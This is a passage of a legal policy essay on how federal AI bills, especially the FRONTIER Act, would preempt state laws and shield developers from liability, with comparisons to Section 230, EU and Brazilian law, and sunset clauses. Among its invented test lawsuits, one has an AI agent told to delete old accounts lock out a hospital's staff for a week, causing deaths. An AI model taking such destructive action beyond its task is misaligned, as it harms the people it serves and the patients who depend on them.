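Section 9 also lets states enforce "generally applicable" laws and "other requirements" that do not target AI developers, rules protecting minors, and rules on their own purchases. It does not mention common-law claims by name. By contrast, a March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, preserved any generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Including that phrase would spare the courts much of the dispute over "requirement".

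### "Specifically regulating" and other federal wording

President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, and the bills since then have used different verbs to define which state laws they would displace. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have barred for three years any state law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model's release.

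No existing preemption clause uses the phrase, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI compared it with similar ones in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) to work out how a court would read it. "Relating to" is broader and would cover any state law that refers to AI. The federal spam law's "expressly regulates" is narrower and covers only a law that names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does rather than what it names, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk as a rule for slaughterhouses, a subject reserved to federal law.

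Under that approach the draft would displace much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock lists a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. He is unsure about laws like Idaho's on chatbots and children, which regulate operators but might force a company to retrain its model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trahan's office agreed the draft would displace California's law requiring summaries of training data. ArcaMax reported that the draft would also displace part of a California law on watermarking. Bullock supported the draft's federal safety rules but thought this clause made the whole bill harmful. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that problem because its list of subjects covers training-data summaries only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

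In 2025, Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI, which raised the question of whether "regulating" also covers lawsuits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo urging senators to reject the plan, claimed that it would end wrongful-death and product liability suits. This overstates the law, because in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a woman killed by a boat propeller, all nine justices read "a law or regulation" as covering what legislatures and agencies enact, not common-law claims.

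The memo had a better argument in the moratorium's exceptions, which treated "civil liability" as a burden that states could not place on AI unless a generally applicable law placed it in the same way on other systems with "comparable functions". This implies the drafters thought the ban covered liability. The exceptions also required a victim to find a comparable system, which the memo called impossible because AI mostly replaces people rather than other systems. That is true of a chatbot that gives medical advice, but less so of software that replaced older software. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

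A trucking case from May 2026 gives the memo's side some new support. *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* concerned a federal law that displaces state rules on trucking services but preserves each state's "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles. A man hurt in a crash had sued the broker that hired the trucking company. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue because common-law duties are a traditional way for states to regulate safety, as Jones, Skelton & Hochuli's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* explains. The broad sense of "regulatory" helped the victim because the word appeared in an exception, but the same sense would help the defendant in a clause that forbids states to regulate.

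Senate negotiators may choose different wording again. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. No bill text had appeared by mid-September (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

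"Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, where a person injured by a breach of the duty can sue. In the version reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could instead ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. Courts rarely let private people sue under a federal statute that does not provide for it. If the bill created the duty, included no provision on private suits and displaced state law on the same risks, a victim could have no court in which to claim damages, even if the developer had broken its federal duty.

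The table sets out which state laws each measure would probably displace.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | Yes, for three years | Mostly, unless "new" spares them | Partly |
| California's training-data summaries | Yes | Yes, for three years | Mostly no | Probably no |
| Texas's ban on building AI to make child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes, for three years | No | Probably no |
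| Idaho's rules on chatbots and children | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably no |
| Negligence and failure-to-warn suits | Disputed | Probably no | Probably no, but open to argument | Unknown |

### One verdict, argued both ways

Suppose the FRONTIER Act passes as written. A developer's own tests show that its model can guide a beginner through making a poison gas, but the developer does not tell its business customers. One customer, a chemical supplier, uses the model to answer questions from the public. Someone gets the instructions from it and injures 60 people with the gas. The victims sue in Missouri, and a jury finds that the developer should have warned the supplier, and that the supplier would then have switched the feature off.

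The developer would argue that Section 9 bars the claim. The jury punished the developer for not telling an "other person" about a model's "capabilities", where the information concerned the "communication" of catastrophic risk, and Section 9 lists disclosures of that kind. The developer would say the verdict is an "other requirement" under *Cipollone* and *Riegel*, and a new one, because no federal rule required it to warn each customer. Calling this an old duty that applies to every manufacturer relies on the high level of generality that Kavanaugh rejected in *Durnell*. The Riegel family had also argued that general injury law was not aimed at medical devices, and Scalia rejected that argument. And if a Missouri jury can decide what a developer must disclose, so can juries in the other 49 states, which would create the patchwork that Congress set out to end.

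The victims would first argue that Section 9's exception protects their claim. The section preserves generally applicable "requirements" in almost the same words that it uses to displace other ones. If a duty to warn is a requirement that Section 9 can displace, it is also one that the exception can preserve, and Missouri's duty is generally applicable because it covers ladders and weedkiller as well as software. The device law in *Riegel* had no such exception in its text. *Riegel* and *Durnell* also involved a federal agency that had approved a particular label and forbidden the company to change it, whereas nothing in Section 9 stops a developer from telling a customer what its tests found.

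The victims have the better argument, mainly because of that exception. But the exception would not end the case, since a savings clause does not rule out every kind of preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal law expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a missing airbag because the suit would have frustrated a federal plan to phase airbags in gradually. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact some of what they publish. A developer could argue that it withheld the test results to avoid publicizing a way of making poison gas, and that a state may not punish it for doing what federal law allowed. The victims would reply that privately warning one customer would not have publicized the method.

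Both sides could wait years to learn who was right. Durnell sued in 2019, won before a jury and in Missouri's appeals court, and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in 2026.

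## Setting an expiry date and deciding who may update the shield

A clause that turns out badly can stay in force much longer than John Durnell's lawsuit lasted. A legislature can amend the shield, a court can reinterpret it or strike it down, and an agency can adjust it if the statute allows. A drafter can also add a sunset clause, which ends the shield on a fixed date unless legislators vote to keep it.

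### Congress amends Section 230

Congress has cut back Section 230's protection from lawsuits once, after the First Circuit ruled in 2016 that it shielded Backpage.com from suits by victims of sex trafficking. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2. Ron Wyden, who co-sponsored Section 230, was one of the two senators who voted against it. President Trump signed it on April 11, 2018. FOSTA lets states prosecute websites for conduct that would break federal trafficking law, and lets victims sue a website whose own conduct amounts to the federal crime. It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

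Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA because it did not want to risk the rest of the site. Federal agents seized Backpage, the site that inspired the law, five days before Trump signed it. Prosecutors charged Backpage's owners under older statutes, so the government did not need FOSTA to close the site.

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to study its effects. The GAO reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime once in three years and that no victim had won damages under the accompanying provision. Prosecutors preferred racketeering and money-laundering charges, which they knew how to prove. Sites had also moved abroad, which made it harder to gather evidence against traffickers. In a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, about a third of the sex workers who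 answered online reported more violence from clients after the law passed and Backpage closed. The sample was small and self-selected, so this finding is a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate.

Judges then had to interpret the amendment. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), victims alleged that Reddit had earned advertising money from forums where users posted sexual images of children. The Ninth Circuit held that FOSTA's exception applies only if the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that turning a blind eye is not enough. The text supports this, since it refers to the conduct "underlying the claim", but few plaintiffs can meet that test. Congress had written the exception with one notorious defendant in mind and had not changed the rule that protected it, so a victim who sends a website a specific complaint is still mostly in Kenneth Zeran's position.

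### Europe separates the shield from the duties

The European Union's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected a host from liability for what users stored, as long as the host did not know the material was illegal and removed it promptly after finding out. The directive required the European Commission to report on it every two years and propose changes where necessary. The Commission published its first report in 2003 but did not keep to the schedule. Legislators replaced the rules only in 2022, with the Digital Services Act.

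The DSA kept the protection almost word for word and added separate duties. Hosts must let people report illegal content and must explain removals. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid check marks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, without having to show that X was liable for any user's post.

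A company that breaks these duties keeps its protection from liability, and a company that never needed the protection must still obey them. This avoids what happened to the American copyright conditions after *Cox v. Sony*, when access providers lost their reason to cooperate. But the duties depend on a regulator willing to enforce them.

Courts kept narrowing the old protection despite the new law. In August 2018 someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The 2000 directive would normally protect a host that acts this fast.

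On December 2, 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that the marketplace was partly responsible under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publishing, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The marketplace could not use the hosting protection to escape these duties.

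Whether the court departed from the legislators' intent is disputed, with good evidence on both sides. The 2000 directive excluded questions covered by data protection law, which favors the court. But the GDPR states that it leaves the hosting protection unaffected, and one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite result. An American drafter could leave the same gap by shielding AI developers from injury suits without mentioning privacy statutes, which would encourage plaintiffs to rewrite their complaints as privacy claims.

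### Brazil's judges write new rules

Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, protected platforms more than either European law did. Under Article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a specific court order to remove it, except for intimate images posted without consent. The article's stated purpose was to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship.

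Two old disputes reached the Supreme Federal Court, one about a fake Facebook profile and the other about a group on Google's former social network Orkut that mocked a teacher. On June 26, 2025, the justices voted 8 to 3 to hold Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights enough. A platform can now be liable for most illegal posts if it ignores a private complaint. Courts will presume it is responsible for illegal content in paid advertisements, and it must act on its own against the mass spread of the most serious illegal material, such as incitement to terrorism or the sexual abuse of children. The court-order rule still applies to defamation, email and private messages.

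The court openly overrode the drafters' clear meaning, which is not reinterpretation in the usual sense. It said its rules would last until Brazil's Congress legislates, and it applied them only to future cases. The best defense of the ruling is that the legislature was stuck. The Senate had passed a platform bill in 2020, but the lower house shelved it in 2023 after heavy lobbying. But the justices also required complaint systems and annual transparency reports, which were not at issue in either the fake profile case or the Orkut group case.

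An American court is unlikely to strike down a federal liability shield for leaving victims with too little compensation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument when it upheld the nuclear liability cap in 1978, and it has not struck down a federal shield on that ground since.

### What agencies can still do after *Loper Bright*

An agency could update a shield faster than a legislature and with more expertise than a court. For forty years, American law made this fairly easy. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the agency could later change that reading. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

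During the argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, imagined Congress passing a law on artificial intelligence. She said Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on that subject, so it would leave gaps and want experts to fill them.

*Loper Bright* still lets Congress give an agency this power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a statute can expressly authorize an agency to define a particular term or fill in the details of a scheme, and can use flexible words such as "reasonable". Courts then decide whether the agency has stayed within those limits. A general instruction to administer the act gives an agency a much weaker basis for updating the shield. The Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly changed its position on whether broadband is a telecommunications service subject to strict rules. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit cited *Loper Bright*, decided the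 question itself, and ruled against the agency.

Section 230 gives no agency such a power. In 2020 the Trump administration asked the same commission to write rules narrowing it, but the commission never did. If it tried today, a judge would owe its definition of "publisher" no deference and would start from *Zeran* and the cases that followed. Bullock raises the same concern about the Great American AI Act draft, which did not make clear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. Bullock would rather Congress wrote the penalty than have an agency infer one from its general powers.

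The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect because it contains the explicit delegations that Roberts described. The U.S. House bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum standards for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary must also define which changes to a model are substantial enough to count, and must revoke a verifier's license if technology has made its methods obsolete.

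The power to change which companies are covered is odder. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures dangerous models, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that the power to "modify" did not let an agency abolish telephone tariffs, and "increase" leaves less room for interpretation. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, but it means that only Congress can respond if developers become able to train dangerous models with less computing than the threshold.

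The delegation also points to subsections (l), (o) and (v) of a section whose definitions are numbered 1 to 22. By alphabetical position, the letters match definitions 12, 15 and 22, so a judge would almost certainly correct the error, but it is easy to fix before anyone litigates it.

One of the bill's delegations gives the Under Secretary influence over the shield itself. Victims can sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct, and an IVO that followed its statutory obligations and the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" has not, as a matter of law, committed willful misconduct. An agency normally has to invite public comment before it issues a regulation, but not before it issues a recommendation. A lenient recommendation on how to test for bioweapons risk could therefore defeat victims' lawsuits without anyone outside the agency getting a chance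 to object to it.

### Whether temporary laws get a second look

A sunset clause makes the shield expire if legislators do nothing. To keep it, its supporters have to assemble a majority again, and by then there will be some years of experience with it to argue about. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in a 2007 article that temporary legislation suits problems that legislators know little about at first but expect to learn more about.

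The record is mixed, as some prominent examples show.

| Law | Original term | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on certain semiautomatic weapons (1994) | 10 years | Let it expire in 2004 |
| Ban on state taxes on internet access (1998) | 3 years | Extended it repeatedly, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| Patriot Act surveillance powers (2001) | 4 years | Made 14 of 16 permanent in 2006, cut back one of the others in 2015, and let the remaining temporary powers lapse in 2020 |
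| Federal backstop for terrorism insurance (2002) | 3 years | Renewed it four times, moving more of the cost to insurers in 2005 and 2015 |
| Liability protection for sharing cyber threat information (2015) | About 10 years | Let it lapse in October 2025 during a government shutdown, then revived it for short periods |

These are well-known laws and not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often a sunset leads to real reconsideration, but they do suggest when it happens. In 2015, Congress cut back the bulk collection of telephone records. Edward Snowden had given members a reason to act by exposing the program two years earlier, and they had to vote because the legal authority for it was about to expire. In 2006, when members knew much less about how the government was using its powers, they made nearly all of those powers permanent.

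The internet tax ban is the closest precedent for AI. It was a federal limit on state power, enacted for three years to protect a young industry, and Congress made it permanent long after the industry had matured. States that already taxed internet access could continue at first, but they too had to stop in 2020. A three-year preemption clause accepted as a compromise could also outlast its term.

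A legislature can order a review without setting an expiry date, but this is less effective. The European Commission missed its review deadlines without consequence, and no amendment followed the GAO's report on FOSTA. Texas has done better with state agencies since 1977 by combining reviews with expiry dates. A commission with its own staff studies each agency and recommends changes before the agency expires, and dozens of agencies have ended or merged as a result. Many other states copied the idea in the late 1970s, but several later dropped or suspended it, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and saved little.

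### The case against sunsets

Investors in long-lived projects need to know which rules will apply when the project is finished. Wind power in the United States, for example, depended on a federal tax credit that Congress let lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. In the year after each lapse, new wind capacity fell by 93, 73 and 77 percent respectively, according to industry figures. Similarly, before the federal backstop for terrorism insurance was due to expire, insurers added clauses letting them withdraw cover if Congress did not renew it.

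The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. A data center may operate for twenty years, but it can run any model, and developers replace their models much sooner. A developer releasing a model in 2027 needs to know which rules will govern a lawsuit filed over it in 2035, but not what the rules will be for models released in 2035. A sunset could meet that need by ending the shield for new models only, much as nuclear plants keep their coverage for life even if Congress stops covering new ones. Developers would then have a reason to rush models out before the deadline, and judges would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

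Renewals also give lobbyists regular work. Rebecca Kysar, a law professor, has argued that temporary tax provisions let members of Congress collect contributions from the same beneficiaries repeatedly. Congress created the research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. If a shield expires every three years, developers with large lobbying budgets will attend every renewal, but future victims won't, because they don't yet know who they are. This is a strong objection to short terms, but developers can also lobby to keep a permanent shield, and blocking a repeal is easier than winning a renewal.

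An expiry date can also let a useful rule lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The cyber threat law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about attacks. Few members of Congress objected to this protection, but it expired in the shutdown. The Great American AI Act draft would have extended it to 2035, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. When the draft came out, the protection was due to expire again at the end of September 2026, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper.

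### Three years in the draft, no end in the bill

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption in the Great American AI Act draft had already brought Congresswoman Lori Trahan significant pushback, even with its three-year limit. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the sunset as "forcing Congress to remain engaged", so that members would have to consider new case law and changes in the technology.

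DLA Piper points out that the draft's main federal duties, on transparency and outside audits, would also have ended after three years. Having the shield and the duties end together matters more than the number of years. A federal law that displaces a state law does not repeal it. In an 1891 case about alcohol sales in Kansas, the Supreme Court held that a state law blocked by federal power became enforceable once Congress removed the obstacle, without the state having to pass it again. If the draft had become law and then lapsed, the California, New York and Illinois statutes would have come back into force unless those states had repealed them. Developers would have lost their uniform rule and the public would have lost the federal audits, giving both a reason to negotiate.

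Bullock objects that three years is a long time in this field. The draft would have blocked the state laws of 2027, 2028 and 2029, which he expects to be more ambitious than existing ones as the risks become harder to deny. Because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he also worries that a 2026 framework could stay in place indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, narrowed the preemption but dropped the end date. Its duties are also permanent, so in principle they still match the preemption. Brad Carson's group, ARI, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the lack of an end date means "permanently tying the hands of states".

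The sponsors did use expiry dates elsewhere in the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. This is a good review requirement, but it applies to the government's power over developers. The bill has no comparable expiry and review for the limit on states or the IVOs' immunity from suit.

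The immunity would be a good candidate for an expiry date, because the argument for it is that insurers would not cover a young auditing profession, and that may change. The bill already requires the GAO to report every year on the market for IVOs, including barriers to entry. Congress could ask the GAO to report on insurance as well, and end the immunity for new assessments once IVOs can buy adequate cover.

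### How the preemption could outlive the duties

The gap could open on the first day, because the FRONTIER Act gives no start date for its preemption and it would therefore take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, and ARI adds that the market for IVOs will take years to develop. During that time, California could be unable to enforce a disclosure law that has applied since January 2026, while the federal replacement was not yet due. Congress could solve this by having each part of the preemption begin when the matching federal duty does.

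Another gap could open if the Under Secretary raised the thresholds. A company that fell below the new thresholds would owe no federal duties, but Section 9 would still protect it, because the section covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. The company's state could not fill the gap with its own disclosure rule.

The most serious possibility is that a court strikes down the duties. Companies have a plausible First Amendment argument against laws that make them publish their policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Safety frameworks are more factual and less political than definitions of hate speech, so the FRONTIER Act's duties have a better chance of surviving, but a developer might well sue.

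If it won, the judge would have to decide whether the rest of the Act survived, which lawyers call severability. Federal courts presume that it does, unless the remainder cannot work alone or Congress evidently would not have passed it on its own. In 2020 the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a ban on robocalls and kept the ban. Section 9 would still work without the disclosure duties because it only restricts states. States would argue that Congress never meant to leave the field unregulated, and they could cite the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the preemption as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies". That is decent evidence of intent, but a sponsor's summary is weak support against a presumption.

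States could also cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), where the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate private companies and displace conflicting state rules, but may not give orders to state legislatures. A preemption clause that remains in force without the federal duties that accompanied it looks a little like such an order. The argument would probably fail, because the Court treated the law that stops states from regulating airline prices as valid, reasoning that it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules. Developers would say Section 9 gives them a similar right.

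The usual severability clause, which critics have faulted the bill for lacking, would make this problem worse. It keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes one part, so it would confirm that the preemption survives. The states need an inseverability clause that ends the preemption of a subject if a court invalidates the federal duties on it. Alaska put an inseverability clause in its 1980 law paying residents a share of the state's oil wealth. When the Supreme Court reviewed that law in 1982, it noted that because of the clause, it did not have to guess what legislators would have wanted.

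Such a clause would also affect who sues. A developer that defeated the federal disclosure duties in court would bring back the state laws, some of which carry their own fines and audits, so it might prefer to keep the federal duties. A developer that minded state laws less than its rivals did could still sue, and a single successful challenge would remove the uniform rule for the whole industry.

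## Testing a draft clause against future lawsuits: a worked example

A drafter can find some of these gaps before a bill passes by inventing lawsuits and trying the draft on them. In *Drafting Federal Law*, a manual for people who write bills for Congress, Hirsch does this with a definition of "domestic violence", using sixteen invented cases. In one, a woman's son-in-law beats her in the home they share. In another, a husband's drunk driving puts his wife in fear for her life. The drafter has to answer yes or no to each.

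The UK government's *Legislative drafting* (2026) shows a similar exercise on an imaginary law about fizzy pineapple drinks. The drafter sends back a one-page clause with 22 numbered comments, many of them questions the ministry had not considered. The government says this kind of analysis is a bigger part of the job than finding the right words.

### The specimen

The clause below is invented, but its thresholds and some of its phrases come from Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have protected developers who published safety documents. For brevity, it omits the bill's list of causes, such as biological weapons.

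> (a) A frontier developer is not liable on any claim relating to a critical harm if, when it released the frontier model, it published a report on the model's risks.
>
> (b) Subsection (a) does not protect a developer that recklessly caused the critical harm.
>
> (c) "Critical harm" means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled.
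>
> (d) "Frontier model" means an AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and "frontier developer" means a person that trained one.

The clause follows the order in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), with the general rule first, then the exception, then the definitions. In each hypothetical suit below, the developer published a report, and the plaintiff could win an ordinary case if the clause did not exist.

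### An agent disables a hospital network

A hospital tells an AI agent to delete old user accounts, and the agent locks the whole staff out for a week. Three patients die in diverted ambulances, and 120 others get surgery or cancer treatment late. The patients and their families sue the developer, and so does the hospital, which lost $40 million. The disruption is realistic. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the University of New Mexico Health System diverted ambulances and canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics after a cybersecurity incident in October 2026. The article does not mention AI.

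Because the clause shields the developer only in large disasters, each side argues the opposite of what it normally would. The developer argues that its agent seriously injured everyone whose treatment came late, which would make the harm critical and mean that even the hospital's claim for lost revenue relates to it. The patients argue that a delay is not an injury until a doctor can show what it did to the body. If only the three deaths count, the shield does not apply.

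Courts have read the nuclear liability act's definition of an incident strictly in the case of the homeowners near Rocky Flats and broadly in the case of the laboratory researcher with cancer. The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have raised the same dispute because it does not define "serious injury".

A redraft could adapt the definition in the PREP Act, the emergency vaccine law, under which an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment, or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. It should also require the developer to prove how many people qualify. Medical experts would still argue about individual cancer patients, but courts would decide in the patients' favor when the evidence was evenly balanced.

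Some members of Congress want the opposite rule for this kind of case. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If Congress passed it, it would override any conflicting state shield.

### A stranger uses a modified open-weight model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so that anyone can download and change the model. Suppose a small company downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and posts the modified version. Someone uses it to make a poison that injures 130 people, who sue both the original developer and the small company.

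On the widest reading, the altered copy is still the frontier model, and the original report covers it. The small company might claim protection too, because fine-tuning is a form of training and the company could repost the original report under its own name. On the narrowest reading, the altered copy is a new model that took very few operations to train, so it is not a frontier model and the clause protects neither defendant.

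Judges faced a similar choice under Section 230 when a website changed or shaped other people's words. They applied the shield to a lightly edited email in *Batzel v. Smith* but not to answers the site required from users in *Roommates.com*.

The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) contains wording that could help. It would make a business that deploys an AI system liable as a developer if the business made a "material and substantial change" to the product. The business would also be liable if it intentionally misused the product contrary to the express warranty and the misuse caused the harm.

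That settles the small company's position but not the original developer's. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. The specimen could use the same idea: "Subsection (a) protects the original developer against harm from a version that someone else modified only if its report tested how easily others could remove the safeguards." Anyone who modifies the model would have to publish a separate report to get any protection.

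### The report left out a known test result

In a test, a developer's staff find that a model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The published report describes forty other tests but omits this one. A year later, someone uses the model for that step, and 200 people die.

The developer argues that subsection (a) requires "a report on the model's risks" and that it published one. The recklessness exception might not help the families much, because it applies only if the developer recklessly caused the deaths, and the omission from the web page did not cause them. The families would have to show that releasing the model was reckless, and the developer would call employees to testify that they thought the safeguards were good enough. On the narrowest reading of the clause, a report that conceals the most important risk is not a report on the model's risks.

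Cases under a 1995 securities law provide close precedents for both readings. The law protects companies from suits over forecasts that turn out wrong if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit protected a drug company even though its warnings had not mentioned the problem that occurred. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit let the investors' suit continue because the company might have left out the risks it considered most serious, and nobody could tell without seeing its internal documents.

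SB 3444 made it a violation to omit a material fact from a certificate that some developers would file with the attorney general, but this rule did not cover the public report. A better clause would say: "A report does not satisfy subsection (a) if it omits a test result that an employee responsible for testing knew about and that concerned the kind of harm that occurred." The clause refers to the employee's knowledge because the developer could otherwise argue that only its executives' knowledge counts, as shipowners have done under the 1851 Act.

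Publishing the virus result might help the next attacker, so the clause could let the developer give dangerous details to a government agency instead, as long as it did so before release.

### A state attorney general sues

A frontier model carries out a cyberattack that causes $1.4 billion in damage. The developer takes two weeks to report it, missing Illinois's 72-hour deadline, and the attorney general sues for a civil penalty.

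The penalty claim plainly relates to the attack in the ordinary sense of the words, and a company that must pay a penalty is liable for it. The attorney general would answer that the late report is a separate wrong and that the clause is about compensating injured people. In December 2024, a federal judge in Texas read the PREP Act broadly when he dismissed the state's consumer-protection suit over Pfizer's statements about its COVID-19 vaccine. The 2005 gun law indirectly supports the narrow reading, because its definition of barred suits includes suits by governments and lists fines and penalties. A judge could conclude that legislators who want to bar government suits do so explicitly.

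Like the Illinois law, California's and New York's frontier laws leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general, according to MultiState. If a shield blocked the attorney general's suits, nobody could enforce the three laws over the largest disasters. The state laws have also become more likely to last. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that none of the three main federal frontier bills would preempt stronger state laws. They include Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have displaced some of those laws.

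An exception for government suits would fix the problem, but it should be narrow. In the 1990s states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and most settled in 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years. Under a general exception for governments, a state could recover its hospital costs from a developer while the patients recovered nothing. The safer wording is: "This section does not limit a government's action for a civil penalty or a court order."

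### An insurer wants its money back

A coding agent sends a faulty update to 300 factories and ruins their machines. The factories' insurer pays $700 million for the machines and $450 million for lost production, then sues the developer. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss.

The developer adds the two sums, gets $1.15 billion, and says the harm is critical. The insurer replies that lost production is not property damage, so the total is only $700 million, which is below the threshold, and the insurer can sue for everything. SB 3444 would have made this harder to resolve, because it counted "damages to rights in property", a phrase that might include lost income or a fall in a company's value. The July FRONTIER text at least excludes losses in the value of shares.

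The words "relating to" would cause a different problem. Suppose the developer's own insurer paid $300 million toward an earlier disaster that did meet the threshold, and then learned that the developer had lied on its application. The insurer's suit to recover the money would be a claim against the developer relating to a critical harm. On the widest reading, the insurer could not recover the money, and insurers would have another reason not to cover AI companies.

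The federal law on employee benefits, which displaces state laws that "relate to" benefit plans, has had this problem since 1974. In *FMC v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court used the law to override a Pennsylvania rule that stopped an employer's health plan from taking reimbursement out of an accident victim's settlement. Five years later, the Court read the phrase more narrowly, pointing out that almost everything relates to everything else if one follows the connections far enough. It upheld New York's surcharges on hospital bills even though they raised costs for the plans.

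Congress can avoid most of this by describing the covered claims and dropping "relating to". The redraft would protect developers from "a claim for death, bodily injury or property damage, including a claim by an insurer that has paid for it, but not a claim under a contract". It would define property damage as the cost of repairing or replacing property.

### A product nobody had thought of

Suppose that in 2034 a company sells a household assistant made of ten thousand small models that train one another every night. No single model took 10^26 operations to train, but their combined training passed that figure years ago. The company published a report in 2030, when the first customers signed up. One night the assistants learn to handle gas heaters unsafely, and 400 people die.

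A generous judge would treat the whole collection as one model and accept the 2030 report as good enough. A strict judge would look at each small model, find none above the threshold, and deny protection. The generous reading has a precedent in the Eleventh Circuit's holding that the 1851 shipping act covered jet skis. *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) supports the strict one. It concerned a 1919 law that punished people who took stolen motor vehicles across state lines, and that covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court held that this did not include an airplane. But the justices were protecting a defendant from a criminal conviction he might not have expected, so the case is weaker authority for reading a civil shield strictly.

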